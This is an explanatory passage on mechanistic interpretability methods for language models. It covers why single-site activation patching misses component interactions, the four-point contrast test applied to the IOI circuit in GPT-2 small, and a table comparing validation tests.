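The same problem affects claims about components. *MIB* patched every connection in a model exactly, one at a time, and built circuits from the connections with the largest effects. It measured how far circuits of various sizes departed from the full model, where 0 is best. On the IOI task, the method scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen connections. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it scored 0.49, not far from the random score of 0.72.

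This method is slow, so the developers used fewer prompts for it, which may explain some of the difference. They also point out that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together.

Kadu and colleagues explain which interactions such an experiment can't detect. Suppose head A's output affects head B, and the numbers *a* and *b* summarise their outputs. When a researcher patches A, B recomputes its output. If the connection is affine (a linear function plus a constant), *b* becomes *ma* + *c*, so the resulting states (*a*, *b*) lie on one line. When the researcher patches B, A keeps its normal value *a*₀, and the states lie on another line. Patching one component at a time, or single-site patching, therefore produces only states on these two lines.

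Now consider the expression

(*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *c*)

The first factor is zero whenever A has its normal value, and the second is zero whenever B has recomputed its output from A, so the product is zero on both lines. A researcher can therefore add any multiple of the product to a theory of how the output depends on the heads without changing the theory's predictions about single-site patching.

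For example, let *a*₀ and *c* be 0 and *m* be 1, and compare the theory that the output is *a* + *b* with the theory that it is *a* + *b* + 5*a*(*b* − *a*).

| Experiment | *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* | *a* + *b* + 5*a*(*b* − *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A, hold B at its normal value | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
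| Patch both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The theories predict the same results for every single-site experiment, but very different results when the researcher controls both heads. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* compares this kind of ambiguity to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that seem identical until someone brings a magnet near them.

Kadu and colleagues calculated how much single-site patching misses if the true theory could be any cubic polynomial in the components' outputs. With two components, a cubic has 10 coefficients. Patching one component moves the outputs along a line, on which the polynomial reduces to a cubic in one variable with four coefficients. The two lines share the unpatched state, so single-site patching gives 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 constraints and leaves three of the 10 dimensions undetermined. For *k* components connected by affine functions,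 it gives 1 + 3*k* constraints.

| Components | Dimensions of the cubic class | Constraints from single-site patching | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

A researcher can determine the whole cubic with joint patching, which sets several components at once, by testing four values of each component in every combination. That takes 16 combinations for two components and 1,024 for five.

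These percentages describe the theories an experiment can't rule out, so they don't mean that a network contains those interactions. They also depend on how the two components are connected. If normalisation connects them, only polynomial interactions of degree 5 or higher can go undetected. If the connection is a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, none can. The proofs concern idealised connections between single numbers, regardless of how a network encodes its variables.

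### How visible the interaction is in trained models

In a trained model, B's recomputed values scatter around a line, so single-site patching gives at least some evidence about the interaction. Kadu and colleagues measured how much evidence it gives in 185 runs across five tasks on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In each run, they patched the outputs of two attention layers. They estimated *a*₀, *m* and *c* from the patched states, without using the model's answers, and calculated the expression above for each state.

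In 171 of the 185 runs, the predicted interaction's mean square was more than ten times as large under joint patching as under single-site patching. In 180 runs, this ratio was higher than for 95% of randomly chosen cubic polynomials. Joint patching would therefore usually reveal the interaction much more clearly if the models contained it, though this measurement doesn't show that they do.

The researchers chose this analysis after inspecting the runs, and many runs shared prompts. When they grouped the runs by model, task and prompt, every run in 28 of the 38 groups exceeded a ratio of ten.

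The range of patched values can also distort comparisons between single-site and joint patching. The single-site patches went beyond the values from the source prompts, while the first joint patches used exactly those values. In 105 runs, joint patching seemed to give less evidence about at least one possible interaction. After the researchers matched the ranges, this happened in only nine runs.

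### Running the two missing combinations

Researchers can test for an interaction directly, without reducing each head to a single number. Let *Y*(*u*, *v*) be the logit difference when they replace A's output with *u* and B's with *v*, and let 0 mean that a head keeps its normal output. The four-point contrast is

*Y*(*u*, *v*) − *Y*(*u*, 0) − *Y*(0, *v*) + *Y*(0, 0)

The contrast measures how much B's effect changes when A changes. In the example above, it is 0 for the additive theory and 8 − (−4) − 2 + 0 = 10 for the other. Single-site patching gives *Y*(0, *v*) and *Y*(0, 0), but B normally recomputes its output when A is patched. The contrast therefore needs two more runs for each pair of replacements, one with A replaced and B held at its normal output, and one with both heads replaced.

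Kadu and colleagues applied this test to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, pairing four S-Inhibition heads with three Name Movers on three prompts. Each run covered 256 combinations of replacements. In the median run of the 31 they analysed, the Name Mover's effect changed by 0.007 logits (root mean square), or 2.62% of its typical size. The largest interaction for any single combination in a run was typically 17.4% of the Name Mover's effect, and the largest across all runs was about 0.30 logits.

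The researchers then repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates, using preregistered criteria. The size of the contrast stayed within both limits for all eight templates, but the limits were fairly loose. One was 0.10 logits, more than ten times the earlier result, and the other was 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect, or about 6.5% of its typical size.

A planned comparison with four early heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive, because most of their contrasts were too close to the computer's rounding error. The registered plan required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues treat the whole result as exploratory.

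A cubic polynomial fitted to the single-site data predicted the contrast with a typical error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming that the contrast was zero. A researcher who used the fitted model to fill in missing runs would have reported a large interaction when the actual one was close to zero.

### Why the circuit still has large interactions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found large interactions in the same circuit, positive for the S-Inhibition head L8H6 and negative for the Name Mover head L9H9. The results are compatible because the experiments hold different things fixed.

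The S-Inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend. In the four-point test, the researcher sets the Name Mover's output, which blocks this route, and then checks whether the two outputs combine additively. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let the Name Movers recompute when they patched L8H6, so the interaction they measured includes the effect of this route.

Suppose B writes 2 when A is on and 0 when A is off, and the output equals what B writes. If a researcher sets B's value directly, changing it from 0 to 2 raises the output by 2 whether A is on or off, so the contrast is zero. If B instead recomputes its value from A, removing B lowers the output by 2 when A is on and has no effect when A is off.

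The experiments on L9H9 differ in how much else they change. Vaidyanathan and colleagues switched everything that bypasses the head to the corrupted prompt, including other heads that can copy the right name. Kadu and colleagues changed one S-Inhibition head and kept the original prompt.

A small contrast is therefore good evidence that two particular outputs combine almost additively for one measure of behaviour, but it doesn't rule out a shared code. When two components each write part of *h* in the sign-and-size example, switching both from positive to negative gives a contrast of 0 for the sign but 2 for the size. A large contrast, like any interaction, doesn't prove sharing either.

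### What each test can detect

The table compares these tests with checks for off-distribution activations and controls on untrained networks. A researcher who suspects a shared non-linear code needs several of these methods, because none is enough on its own to show that an effect belongs to one variable in one component.

| Test | Error it detects | What it needs | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
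| Cause and isolation scores | An edit that changes other variables too | A list of the other variables, and prompts that reveal each one | More prompts for every variable | Variables missing from the list; whether a side effect comes from sharing or later computation |
| Identifying controls | Credit to the wrong variable when several predict the same answer | Rival explanations, and sources for which they disagree | Several sets of sources per variable | Explanations nobody proposed; a subspace that carries several variables |
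| Random subspace of equal size | A learned subspace that matters no more than an arbitrary one | A random subspace, ideally matched for the size of the change | Low: a second set of runs | Which variable the subspace carries |
| Transfer between contexts | A subspace that carries the variable only in some contexts | Sources from other contexts, with the same and opposite values | More combinations of prompts | Whether the variable is absent elsewhere or has a different code |
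| Joint patching | Interactions that single-site patching can't reveal | Control of several components at once, over matched ranges | Grows rapidly with the number of components | Combinations nobody ran; how the components encode their variables |
| Four-point contrast | A component's effect that changes when another component changes | Two heads whose outputs the researcher can set, and a measure of rounding error | Two extra runs per pair of replacements | Effects through recomputation; other components and other measures of behaviour |
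| Off-distribution checks | Edits that work through unusual activations | A sample of normal activations, often from later layers too | Low for distances, higher for checks on later layers | Normal-looking activations with the wrong value of another variable |
| Untrained-network controls | Alignment maps that find the variable in almost any network | Randomised or partly trained versions of the network | A new search for every control network | False links that rely on features learned in training |
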